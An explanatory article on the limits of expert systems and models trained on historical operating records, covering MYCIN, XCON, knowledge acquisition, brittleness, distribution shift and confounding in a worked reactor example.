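# What expert systems and models trained on historical records can and cannot know

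## What are these systems, and what does each take from the past?

An expert system is a program that reasons with facts and if-then rules obtained mainly from human specialists. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from hand-written instructions. Engineers use both to monitor equipment, forecast its behaviour, and recommend or make adjustments. An expert system takes from the past the conclusions that specialists reached over their careers, as far as they could put them into words, while a learned model takes the regularities that a fitting procedure found in logged measurements. People were running the equipment for much of that time, and their decisions affected what there was to log.

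The distinction still matters in law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what software the EU's AI Act covers, distinguish between approaches that learn from data and approaches, including expert systems, that use rules, facts and relationships encoded by human experts.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

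In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a well-documented early expert system, to advise physicians on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes a program with two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine is a general procedure that applies those rules to each case. Because the two are separate, someone can correct a rule without changing the procedure. Two specialists, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, stated rules at project meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, used a working prototype to quickly show them what followed from their rules. Researchers use the term "knowledge engineering" for this work of getting an expert's knowledge into a program.

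Shortliffe prints several of the rules in *Details of the Consultation System*. Under RULE037, if an organism has not yet been identified with certainty and is Gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

Suppose the program's current goal is to establish an organism's class. The engine looks up the rules whose conclusions bear on class and reaches RULE037. The organism's identity is not yet established, so the first condition holds. The engine has no stored fact about the stain, so it prompts the physician, who enters "Gram-negative". It gets the answers on shape and oxygen the same way. The rule then fires, and the engine stores the conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1 that MYCIN's builders used to grade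 evidence. Other rules can use that conclusion in their own conditions. If the physician had not known the stain result, the engine would have ignored the rule.

This procedure, which works back from a goal to the facts that would establish it, is called backward chaining. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies the rules to derive what follows.

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The 1975 rules referred to 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or whether the patient had a fever, and Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that these covered everything of clinical relevance. An expert system can describe a case only in the terms its builders gave it, which is one reason its rules fail outside their domain.

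### A cooled reactor

Consider a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Feed flows in continuously, coolant at 20 °C runs through a jacket around the tank, and an operator keeps the contents near 80 °C by adjusting the coolant flow, either by hand or through an automatic controller. The strength of the feed varies, so the heat it releases (the heat load) varies too, between about 120 and 180 kilowatts. Write T for the temperature, F for the coolant flow in litres per minute and Q for the heat load in kilowatts. To a first approximation,

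C · dT/dt = Q − k · F · (T − 20)

where C is the heat capacity of the contents and k measures how well heat passes into the coolant. The temperature holds steady when the heat coming in equals the heat going out. With k at 0.05, a load of 150 kilowatts needs 50 litres a minute to stay at 80 °C, a load of 120 needs 40, and a load of 180 needs 60. The numbers are invented, and the equation leaves out the fact that hotter mixtures usually react faster, but it is enough to work with.

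An expert system for this reactor might include a rule to suspect deposits on the cooling surface if the temperature is above 85 °C and the coolant valve is fully open. The system can have this rule only if someone encountered that situation or worked it out, and then thought to mention it.

### How a learned model gets its parameters

A learned model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A very simple one for the reactor would predict the temperature ten minutes ahead as a·T + b·F + c·Q + d. The training data are past sets of readings, each paired with the temperature that followed. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines training data as the data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". The fitting procedure finds the values of a, b, c and d that minimize the average squared difference between the predicted and actual temperatures.

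Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the general form. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, a model f and a loss L that scores each error, fitting minimises

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

That expression uses only examples already collected. A small average error on them indicates a small error in use only if there are enough examples and new cases come from the same distribution as those examples.

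Industrial models have the same structure but many more parameters. *Staying Alive* (2025) describes a neural network for a fluid catalytic cracker, a core unit of an oil refinery. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and predicts 31 process variables over 60 time steps from the starting state and 15 external inputs. Its training data came from a simulator and covered only normal operation, with two days at a constant feed rate and seven at varying rates. A plain fully connected network of that size has roughly nine thousand parameters, and an engineer cannot read any one of them as a statement about the refinery the way a physician can read RULE037.

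Another common kind of learned model is the soft sensor, which estimates a quantity the plant cannot measure continuously, such as product quality, from quantities it can. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026), engineers usually validate such a model and then freeze its parameters, because changing them would invalidate the certification. The parameters then remain a fixed summary of the period the model's data came from.

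### What the operating record contains, and what it leaves out

The model's data on that period comes from the operating record, which is the logged measurements, settings and operator actions of a plant or machine. Most large plants keep this record in a database called a historian. Emerson's product sheet *Ovation Process Historian* lists sensor values, laboratory data, alarm messages and operator action messages among the data that one such database collects. The research plant in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) stores a reading from every sensor once a second. A separate log records the time whenever a setting changes or a safety threshold is crossed, and an electronic journal tracks changes to the equipment.

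A stretch of the reactor's record might look like this.

| Time | Temperature (°C) | Coolant flow (L/min) | Mode | Logged event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 80.1 | 50 | Automatic, setpoint 80 | None |
| 14:05 | 80.0 | 50 | Manual | Operator switches coolant to manual |
| 14:06 | 79.9 | 58 | Manual | Operator sets flow to 58 |
| 15:40 | 80.2 | 58 | Manual | Laboratory result for 14:10 feed sample: 174 kW |

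The setpoint is the target that the automatic controller works towards, and the mode shows whether the controller or the operator is moving the valve. According to *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), plants in routine operation often leave their advanced control loops in manual, and their composition analysers are frequently out of service. The same column of coolant-flow data can therefore contain both values set by a fixed control law and values that reflect an operator's judgement.

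Suppose an operator raised the coolant flow at 14:06, when the temperature was exactly where it should be, because a colleague upstream had telephoned to warn of stronger feed. The call is not in the record, which shows only an unexplained increase in coolant followed by a temperature that hardly moved.

Even detailed logs of what operators did can leave their thinking to be guessed. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) worked with a simulated formaldehyde plant. From its logs they could extract when an operator switched the cooling water from automatic to manual, which alarms the operator silenced, and how many procedures and display screens the operator opened. They add that working plants record manual interventions in audit trails and data historians, but people rarely analyse them, perhaps because of how historians record data and what they were originally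 for.

Zong and colleagues point out that engineers record some reasons, such as a decline in ore grade or a change of reagent, in shift reports and maintenance logs. The deployed soft sensor cannot take those notes as input.

Records usually contain no trace of the options an operator considered and rejected. An operator who raised the coolant may have considered cutting the feed instead. Even a careful note saying so would not include the temperatures that cutting the feed would have produced, which an analyst would most like to have. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes the same point about medicine: nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it.

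Parts of the physical situation are missing too. The simulated plant in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* has 50 internal state variables and 28 channels through which disturbances can enter, but its instruments return 41 noisy measurements. The staff of a real plant cannot look up the unmeasured values as a simulator's programmer can.

### Forecasts, decisions and explanations

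Here, saying that a program "knows" something about the reactor means only that it reliably answers a certain kind of question correctly. We need to distinguish between kinds of question when considering what a program could know from such sources.

Suppose feed with a heat load of 180 kilowatts is about to arrive. If operation continues as usual, the temperature will stay near 80 °C, because this plant's operators raise the coolant flow when the feed is strong. If someone instead fixes the flow at 40 litres a minute, the equation above gives a steady temperature of 110 °C. The two figures differ because only the first, the forecast, includes the operators' habits. A question about why concerns something that has already happened. If the temperature reached 88 °C last night, for example, we might ask whether the strong feed or the operator's slow response was responsible, and whether an adjustment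 ten minutes earlier would have prevented it.

Pearl arranges these as a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, with a notation for each.

- P(y | x) is the probability of y given that we observe x.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y given that we set x ourselves and then observe z.
- P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

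A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about association and intervention, but the reverse is not true. Pearl claims that passive observation alone, no matter how much of it there is, cannot establish what an intervention will do.

A forecast therefore needs only association, as long as everyone carries on as before. A control decision needs knowledge of interventions, because it involves choosing an input. A diagnosis needs counterfactual knowledge if it names the cause of a particular event, but people also use "diagnosis" more loosely. Pearl classes the question "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" as association, and RULE037 is an inference of that kind, from a stain and a shape to a likely family of bacteria. A rule's if-then form does not show which kind of knowledge it contains. MYCIN's RULE060 recommends drugs against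 *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin at 0.99 and tetracycline at 0.28, so it rests on what the people who wrote it believed the drugs would do.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known outcomes, at the level of association. It places bandit algorithms, which learn by trying actions and observing the results, at the level of intervention. The difference lies largely in the data, because the same formula fitted to a properly randomised experiment would estimate the effects of actions. Operating records do contain actions, but operators changed the inputs in response to the reactor, and data from such a closed loop can be misleading about cause and effect.

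### When new conditions differ from the record

The terms for change between past and present are not entirely settled. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) credits a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues with the first attempt to standardise them. Distribution shift is the broadest term and covers any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It includes a change as small as a new crew running the reactor at 78 °C instead of 80 °C.

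In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between input and output, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the plant signs a contract for stronger feed, and loads of 175 kilowatts, which used to be rare, become common. Any given load and flow still produce the same temperature as before.

In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, whether or not the inputs do. For example, if deposits on the cooling surface lower k from 0.05 to 0.04, a load of 150 kilowatts with 50 litres a minute settles at 95 °C instead of 80 °C. *SHIFT15M* (2021), a fashion dataset built for studying such changes, uses the same two names for the same conditions. Tamang and colleagues call a change in P(y | x) "semantic shift", a term they associate especially with new categories that appear after training.

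Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends partly on the model's inputs. The stronger feed is a covariate shift for a model that takes in the heat load. The same change is concept drift for a model that takes in only temperature and coolant flow, because a reading of 80 °C and 50 litres a minute now precedes a rise more often than it used to. Zong and colleagues list hidden changes in load among five common sources of mismatch in industrial models, along with sensor offsets, sensor scaling, and changes in response speed and in the relation between the model's internal state and its target.

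Extrapolation is prediction for combinations of conditions and actions that the data do not contain. Predicting the temperature at a load of 210 kilowatts is extrapolation if the record stops at 180. Unlike shift, which describes a body of data, extrapolation describes a single prediction, so either can occur without the other. For example, the contract for stronger feed causes a shift but may never take the reactor past 180 kilowatts.

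The word "combinations" in that definition matters because two values can each be familiar without ever having occurred together. The reactor's record covers loads from 120 to 180 kilowatts and flows from 40 to 60 litres a minute, but the operator matched flow to load, so the data lie in a narrow diagonal band across the rectangle formed by those ranges. A load of 180 with a flow of 40 is outside that band, and it is the case that ends at 110 °C. A load of 210 with a flow of 70 uses two new values but continues the old pattern, and the equation gives 80 °C.

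*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) found that most earlier work gave each variable its own limits, although industrial data usually do not fill the resulting rectangle. A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the data points. With two variables, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Engineers commonly call predictions inside the hull interpolation and those outside it extrapolation.

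The hull can still include conditions under which the plant has never run. If the reactor had only ever run on a weak feed of about 120 kilowatts and a strong one of about 180, then 150 kilowatts with 50 litres a minute would fall inside the hull with no data near it. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore require both that a point lie inside the hull and that the data around it be dense enough before the model is trusted there.

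## What could expert systems know, and why did they fail outside their rules?

An engineer can draw a boundary around the data behind a learned model, as with the reactor's narrow band of loads and flows. An expert system's rules have no such boundary because nobody lists the cases behind them, which are those the specialists had met or could imagine. To find out what an expert system could know, we have to look at how its builders got the rules from the specialists.

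### Getting rules out of a specialist

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) draws on three industrial projects to describe the usual procedure for building an expert system. A knowledge engineer collects five to ten test cases and watches one expert work through several of them, because the expert's own description of the work leaves things out. The engineer writes down the apparent method in half-formal language, then tries to solve a case by following that text exactly. The expert quickly spots missing steps. After several rounds the engineer brings in other experts, and then builds a prototype, most of which the team should expect to throw away.

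The reactor operator might begin with the rule "if the temperature passes 85 °C, open the coolant valve". The engineer tries it on a logged case in which one reading jumped to 86 and the next fell back to 80. The operator says she would have ignored the 86, because the probe always spikes when someone starts the stirrer. The engineer then adds a condition about how long the temperature has been high. Neither of them would have thought to discuss the stirrer before seeing this case.

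A program called R1 went through this process at industrial scale. Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large computer maker, let customers choose among about 420 components for its VAX machines, so most orders were unique. Someone had to work out which parts each order was missing and where every part should go. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built R1 to do this, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

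In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes starting in December 1978 with two manuals and a few days of teaching from a Digital engineer. By April 1979 he had a prototype of about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly, and he guessed that it contained half the necessary knowledge. By September it had 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

Most of R1's new rules came from its mistakes. When experts found a fault in its output, they discussed it with McDermott, who could usually write one rule to fix the fault and several more for related situations it had brought to the expert's mind. He concluded that experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when the program's errors showed them what was missing. McDermott (1980) adds in *R1* that much of this knowledge was not written down. The experts could list the main subtasks and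 knew particular situations in great detail, but the idea of estimating how much they knew was foreign to them.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist whom *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits with the term "knowledge engineering", called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field. A computer can apply thousands of rules quickly, but each one takes hours of conversation with a specialist whose employer usually needs them for other work. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital's XCON grew from about 700 rules to 3,500 over more than 50 person-years of work. That is a net gain of roughly one rule per person per week, although some of that time also went into rewriting and testing.

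### What the rules left out

Some of an expert's skill is tacit, meaning that the person can use it but can't describe it. Experts swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two of R1's subtasks, so he coded those subtasks as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and the rewritten program needed about 25 rules in place of the procedures. Textbooks did not fill such gaps. Bobrow and colleagues point out that before DENDRAL, an early program that worked out molecular structures from instrument readings, chemistry books gave examples of how to interpret the readings but never explained how to list the possible molecules systematically.

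The rules also left out the reasons behind them. William Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to teach medical students with the rules of MYCIN, the infectious-disease program. One rule he examines, RULE543, applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It gives some weight to three possible causes: *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). A physician can explain that corticosteroids suppress the immune system, which allows infection by bacteria that a healthy body keeps in check. The rule links corticosteroids to these bacteria but leaves out the effect on the immune system.

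MYCIN's explanation facility let users type WHY in response to a question to see the rule that needed the answer, and type WHY again to see the next rule in the chain. But Clancey (1981) explains in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the program could not justify the rules themselves, because the people who wrote them had seen no need to record why the parts of each rule belonged together. He notes that experts can break a rule in a difficult case because they know its justification. Suppose a patient took a first steroid tablet this morning, so the condition in RULE543 is true. MYCIN would apply the rule at full strength, although a physician would discount it because the patient's immune system has hardly changed.

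MYCIN's RULE543 listed "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" for a reason, and that order affected the sequence of questions. But MYCIN tried competing rules simply in numerical order. Someone reading the rules later could not tell which sequences reflected medical judgement.

Experts also disagree, and a system built from one expert's rules hides this. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil wells, learned late in the project that their expert's style was very different from that of many colleagues. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) reports an experiment by Mildred Shaw in which geologists each built a knowledge base for the same subject, then reviewed one another's work and, twelve weeks later, their own. One geologist understood only about three-fifths of what she had written. In one pairing, a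 geologist understood 31.2% of a colleague's knowledge base and agreed with 8.3% of it. These are some of the more striking results from a small group, so they don't show how much experts disagree in general.

### How well the rules worked on their own ground

Despite these losses, expert systems could perform very well on the cases they were built for. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases from hospital records, including at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. The unmodified program and eight people each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a senior research fellow, a resident and a medical student, all of whom could use reference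 books and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and in a standard format. The specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" includes the first two ratings.

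| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

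MYCIN came first by only two ratings out of eighty, so it is safer to say that it matched the best of the faculty than that it was better. It also recommended few drugs, whereas the hospital's physicians had used two or three in eight cases, six of which needed one or none. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win over a majority of the evaluators, it had recommended penicillin alone, and many evaluators wanted a second drug or a different combination. The five faculty members, who were recognised specialists, averaged only 55.5%, which means that the evaluators rejected nearly half of their prescriptions and that the program had no agreed right answer to learn.

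All ten patients had meningitis, so the test could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient who had something else. The test also relied on a person to examine each patient and decide which findings to put in the summary. Yu and colleagues treat acceptance by physicians and effects on patient care as open questions.

XCON had a longer trial, in daily use. In October and November 1979, six experts checked its configurations of the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a level of detail that human configurers didn't normally work out. Digital began using the program in January 1980 and expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long.

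Between May and December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 configured. McDermott says the causes divided fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and misunderstandings by whoever filed the report. If each report concerned a separate order, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. McDermott explained that the 50 test orders had been a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that R1 was still "a very inexperienced configurer".

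By 1986 XCON had improved greatly, and Bobrow and colleagues report that it correctly handled more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, gives 95–98% accuracy over 80,000 orders and estimated savings of $25 million a year. But XCON needed constant revision. It had 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year, or some sixty a week. Polit, a Digital employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers had needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over XCON.

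The revisions were partly corrections and partly responses to change. The early system gained about 2,500 rules. Bobrow and colleagues attribute about half of them to refining what the system already did, about 35% to handling new types of computer, and 15% to extending the task itself, for example to laying out cabinets on a customer's floor.

### Operators' rules in control rooms

Process plants used the same approach. Around 1980 the Danish company F. L. Smidth began to control cement kilns with fuzzy rules based on how operators ran them. Fuzzy rules use words such as "high" that can be partly true. Suppose "high" rises from 0 at 80 °C to 1 at 90 °C on our reactor, and "normal" falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. One rule adds 10 litres of coolant a minute when the temperature is high, and another leaves the flow alone when it is normal. At 84 °C, "high" is true to degree 0.4 and "normal"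 to degree 0.6, so the controller adds 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 litres a minute. The flow changes smoothly with temperature, much as it would under a good operator. But at 110 °C the controller adds the same 10 litres a minute as at 90 °C, because the rules have no category above "high".

The drug company Eli Lilly built a rule-based expert system to review data from the fermentors at one of its plants. A specialist named Phil had been spending about 40 hours a month on this work. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) quotes the company's engineers on the results. Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that the system reliably reached the conclusions he would have reached, and it took over that part of his job. It paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion about a fermentor was uncertain. Phil took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's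 other experienced staff.

The measured benefit was a saving of 40 hours of labour a month. The quoted passage gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms. Phil agreed with the system, but this is weak evidence that he or the system was right, because the system copied his judgement. The pager may have been the best part of the design, but after 1993 its calls no longer reached Phil.

### Why the rules broke down

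Engineers call a system brittle if it works well up to some limit and then fails abruptly. Douglas Lenat, who later founded the Cyc project, liked to tell an anecdote about a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty car. R1 did something similar on real orders. Its early version placed cabinets in a straight line, as if every computer room were indefinitely long, so it could not determine the exact length of some cables. It still produced a floor layout for every order.

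Three different faults can produce behaviour like this, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes no rule applies. Suppose the reaction in our tank dies out and the contents cool to 60 °C while unreacted feed accumulates. This is dangerous because all that feed may later react at once. An expert system whose only rule concerns temperatures above 85 °C prints nothing, and an operator could easily conclude that the tank is safe. R1 had this weakness by design. If no rule for a subtask matched, the program moved on under the assumption that "all that can be done has been done", whether the subtask was finished or the program lacked a rule it needed.

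In other cases a rule applies but depends on an unstated condition. Whoever wrote the reactor's deposits rule (above 85 °C with the valve fully open) assumed that coolant arrives at 20 °C. In a hot summer it arrives at 30 °C. With a load of 180 kilowatts and a full flow of 60 litres a minute, a clean reactor then settles at 30 + 180/(0.05 × 60) = 90 °C. The rule fires even though there are no deposits, and the crew shuts the plant down to clean it.

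One of R1's main features depended on an unstated condition. When an order lacked a necessary part, the program added it. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made the output less useful. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and for these the plant assembled what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest. R1's diagrams showed the complete machine, which the plant wasn't going to build yet. The rules did what their author intended, but he had misunderstood how the plant handled incomplete orders.

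The conditions that rules depend on can also change after the rules are finished. Xerox researchers spent three months on Darn, a prototype that helped technicians repair a troublesome disk unit. They then had to stop for three months, and by the time they returned, the company had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board.

The remaining fault is that the program cannot detect either problem. If no rule mentions the temperature of the incoming coolant, the program cannot take a hot summer into account. MYCIN's certainty factors do not help with this. The 0.4 for *E. coli* in RULE543 is the strength of the evidence if the rule suits the patient, and MYCIN has no measure of whether it does. McDermott had expected to write rules that would recognise an incorrect configuration in progress, but he found that R1 could do without them. When his team rewrote the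 program, they also removed about 100 rules that checked whether a goal had been reached. Leaving out these checks was efficient on familiar orders, but it meant that plant staff had to rely mainly on paper forms to find errors.

Faults in an expert system can stay hidden for a long time. Preece and Shinghal, cited by Menzies, found numerous logical anomalies in five expert systems in regular use. The systems apparently worked because ordinary cases never reached the defective rules. Good performance on past cases is therefore little evidence of how a system will handle the next unusual one.

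### Deeper models, common sense and smaller tasks

Researchers at the time knew about these problems and proposed several remedies. One was to give programs "deep" knowledge, meaning a model of how the device or disease works. MYCIN was "shallow" because it linked symptoms to diseases and treatments without a model of the body. *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) describes hopes for a second generation of systems that would keep the practical rules and add such a model underneath. An early example was Sophie, which used knowledge of how a physical device works to predict its output and, if the actual output differed, work out which parts might be broken.

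In the reactor example, the model can distinguish two situations that the shallow rule treats alike. Suppose the temperature is 90 °C at full coolant flow and a load of 180 kilowatts. If the coolant arrives at 30 °C, the heat equation predicts 90 °C, which matches the measurement. If the coolant arrives at 20 °C, the equation predicts 80 °C. The ten-degree gap suggests that k has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.043, as it would if deposits had formed on the surface. The program can also use the mismatch between prediction and measurement to detect that something is wrong.

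Deep models partly address this weakness, but they have unstated conditions too. A program that used our simplified reactor equation could attribute a temperature rise to deposits when the reaction had actually sped up. A causal model's conditions are usually fewer and easier to find than a rule's, because the model's terms correspond to physical things that an engineer can check. In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues judged such systems too slow for anything but research. Faster computers have since removed much of that obstacle, but someone still has to build an adequate model of each plant, and engineers now often combine physical equations with parts fitted to data.

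Lenat's answer was to give programs the knowledge every adult has. For example, a program would not diagnose a car with measles if it included the fact that cars are not alive. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. He predicted that once Cyc had enough of them, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. The project accumulated about 30 million assertions, using some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but Cyc never reached the stage of learning the rest on its own.

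Cyc is weak evidence that common sense would not help expert systems, because the project never reached the state in which Lenat expected it to work. It is stronger evidence of how much work it takes to write common sense down by hand. Common sense would have helped with only some of the failures above. It is enough to rule out measles in a car, but it does not include how a Digital factory handles incomplete orders or how warm the coolant gets in August.

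Two years into Cyc, Bobrow and colleagues called common sense "a tar pit that should be avoided". They recommended smaller tasks that would take an expert an hour or two, come up routinely, and need little common sense or understanding of human intentions. In Britain this worked well. Shadbolt quotes the researcher Alan Bundy, who observed in 1987 that a typical commercial success had fewer than 100 rules, ran on a personal computer, and diagnosed faults in one piece of equipment. Bundy had not expected such simple systems to solve so many valuable problems.

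Of the three remedies, restricting systems to small tasks had by far the best practical record. It makes gaps in the rules less likely and leaves a person to decide which cases the program should see. But the rules still need updating as the world changes. XCON configured VAX computers, which was about as well bounded as a commercially important task could be, and half of its rules still changed every year.

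### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that expert systems rested on a mistake about expertise. He and his brother Stuart argued that experts, unlike beginners, mostly don't follow rules. A new operator follows the manual and opens the coolant valve at 85 °C. A veteran draws on thousands of remembered situations to recognize a familiar kind of trouble and respond to it. If an engineer insists on hearing the veteran's rules, the veteran falls back on the kind beginners use, so a program built from them might become competent but not expert.

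MYCIN's evaluation counts against Dreyfus's prediction in its general form, because specialists rated its advice at least as highly as faculty members' advice without knowing the source. A defender of Dreyfus could reasonably reply that everyone in the test worked from a written summary, which left out the looking and listening at the bedside that he considered most characteristic of expertise. The result shows that rules can match experts once someone has put the situation into words.

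A related objection concerns whether written knowledge can ever be complete. Menzies accepts that people revise what they know by using it, so no written version is final, but he rejects the stronger claim that written symbols are the wrong medium for knowledge altogether.

His evidence for the weaker claim includes Garvan ES-1, a system that interpreted results from a biochemical testing unit. Although the unit did not change during the system's lifetime, maintainers kept finding major errors and insights for years, and simple rules grew long and confusing. A straight line and a slowly flattening curve fitted the system's growth in size about equally well, and the system went out of service before anyone could tell which was right. The sponsors of its successor, PIERS, set aside a permanent budget for an expert to review its diagnoses and change some of the rules every day.

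Menzies disputes the stronger claim using one example. In 1987 the AI researcher Drew McDermott, once a leading advocate of logic, gave up on it and cited Kenneth Forbus's theory of how people reason about physical processes as something that could not be put into logical form. Other researchers later translated that theory into a system that turned out to be logic-based. McDermott's example was therefore wrong, but this doesn't establish whether a veteran's feel for a machine could also be put into logical form.

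R1's history fits neither extreme very well. As Dreyfus would have expected, Digital's experts could not have written down 750 rules on request. But when they saw a bad configuration, they could explain what was wrong with it, and their explanations worked as rules.

### What became of the systems

Four of the six landmark systems that Shadbolt lists from the field's early years never got beyond prototypes. Commercial systems did somewhat better. Grandon Gill, an information-systems researcher, traced a group built in the early and mid-1980s and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had faltered because users did not accept them, their developers left, nobody managed the handover to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure.

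This complicates the view that expert systems failed because they were brittle. However, brittle rules need constant maintenance, which a company cannot provide once it loses its developers, so the organisational and technical explanations overlap. Some of the technology also survived. Gaines reports that by 2000 most of the companies that had sold tools for building expert systems were gone, but ordinary business software had absorbed their methods as "business rules".

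A current language model can read manuals, shift reports and interview transcripts and draft hundreds of candidate rules in an afternoon, compared with Digital's one rule per person per week. That helps with knowledge people have already written down or said, but experts did not express much of what R1 needed until they saw a wrong configuration and objected. A language model could speed this up too, by generating awkward cases to put to the expert. The expert would still have to judge each answer, and someone would still have to tell the system that the coolant now arrives at 30 °C.

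## How much do operating records reveal about what causes what?

A plant's operating records can hide what its controls do, because operators were correcting the plant while the instruments took the readings. The records do preserve details that specialists may forget to mention in interviews, such as what the stirrer was doing or how hot a summer was.

### Two operators and one coolant valve

Take the reactor near its usual working point, with a heat load of 150 kilowatts, a coolant flow of 50 litres a minute and a temperature of 80 °C. Let d be the departure of the load from 150, in steps of 10 kilowatts, and u the departure of the flow from 50, in steps of about 1.7 litres a minute. For small departures, the temperature settles at

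T = 80 + 4d − 2u

Each step of extra load heats the tank by 4 degrees, and each step of extra coolant cools it by 2. The load has a variance of 1, and no instrument logs it. An analyst who wants to know how the coolant affects the temperature has only the records of temperature, T, and coolant, u.

Suppose an experienced operator hears about the load from a colleague upstream and offsets it almost exactly. The operator's rule is u = 2d + e, where e is a small random variation, unrelated to the load, with a variance of 0.01. The analyst fits a straight line to temperature against coolant flow. The slope of that line is the covariance of T and u divided by the variance of u, and substituting the equation for T gives

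slope = Cov(T, u) / Var(u) = 4 · Cov(d, u) / Var(u) − 2

The −2 is the true effect of the coolant. The other term is a bias caused by coolant and load moving together. Here Cov(d, u) is 2 and Var(u) is 4 + 0.01, so the slope is 8/4.01 − 2, or about −0.005, and the coolant seems to do nothing. Substituting the operator's rule into the temperature equation gives T = 80 + 4d − 2(2d + e) = 80 − 2e. Because the load cancels out, the record shows large changes in coolant but hardly any in temperature.

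If the operator corrects only half as much, with u = d + e, then Cov(d, u) is 1, Var(u) is 1.01, and the slope is 4/1.01 − 2, or about +1.96. When the feed is strong, the operator adds more coolant, but not enough to keep the tank from getting hotter. The fitted line therefore wrongly suggests that coolant heats the tank.

Collecting more of the same data does not remove the bias. With 10,000 independent readings from the experienced operator, the usual 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.007 to −0.003. With a million readings, it shrinks to within 0.0002 of −0.005. Extra readings reduce only the random error, so the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong number. The bias stays the same size as long as the operator behaves the same way.

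### Happenstance data

The statistician George Box used the term "happenstance data" for data that accumulate without being planned to answer a question. Box (1990), in *Quality Improvement*, describes how Ronald Fisher met the problem in 1919 at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, where he had some seventy years of wheat yields and rainfall to analyse. Many disturbing factors had affected the yields. A laboratory could have excluded them, but its results might not have applied to a farmer's field. Fisher therefore ran designed experiments in the field itself, and deliberate test moves in a plant follow the same idea. Box calls the unseen influences "lurking variables", and the reactor's unlogged heat load is an example.

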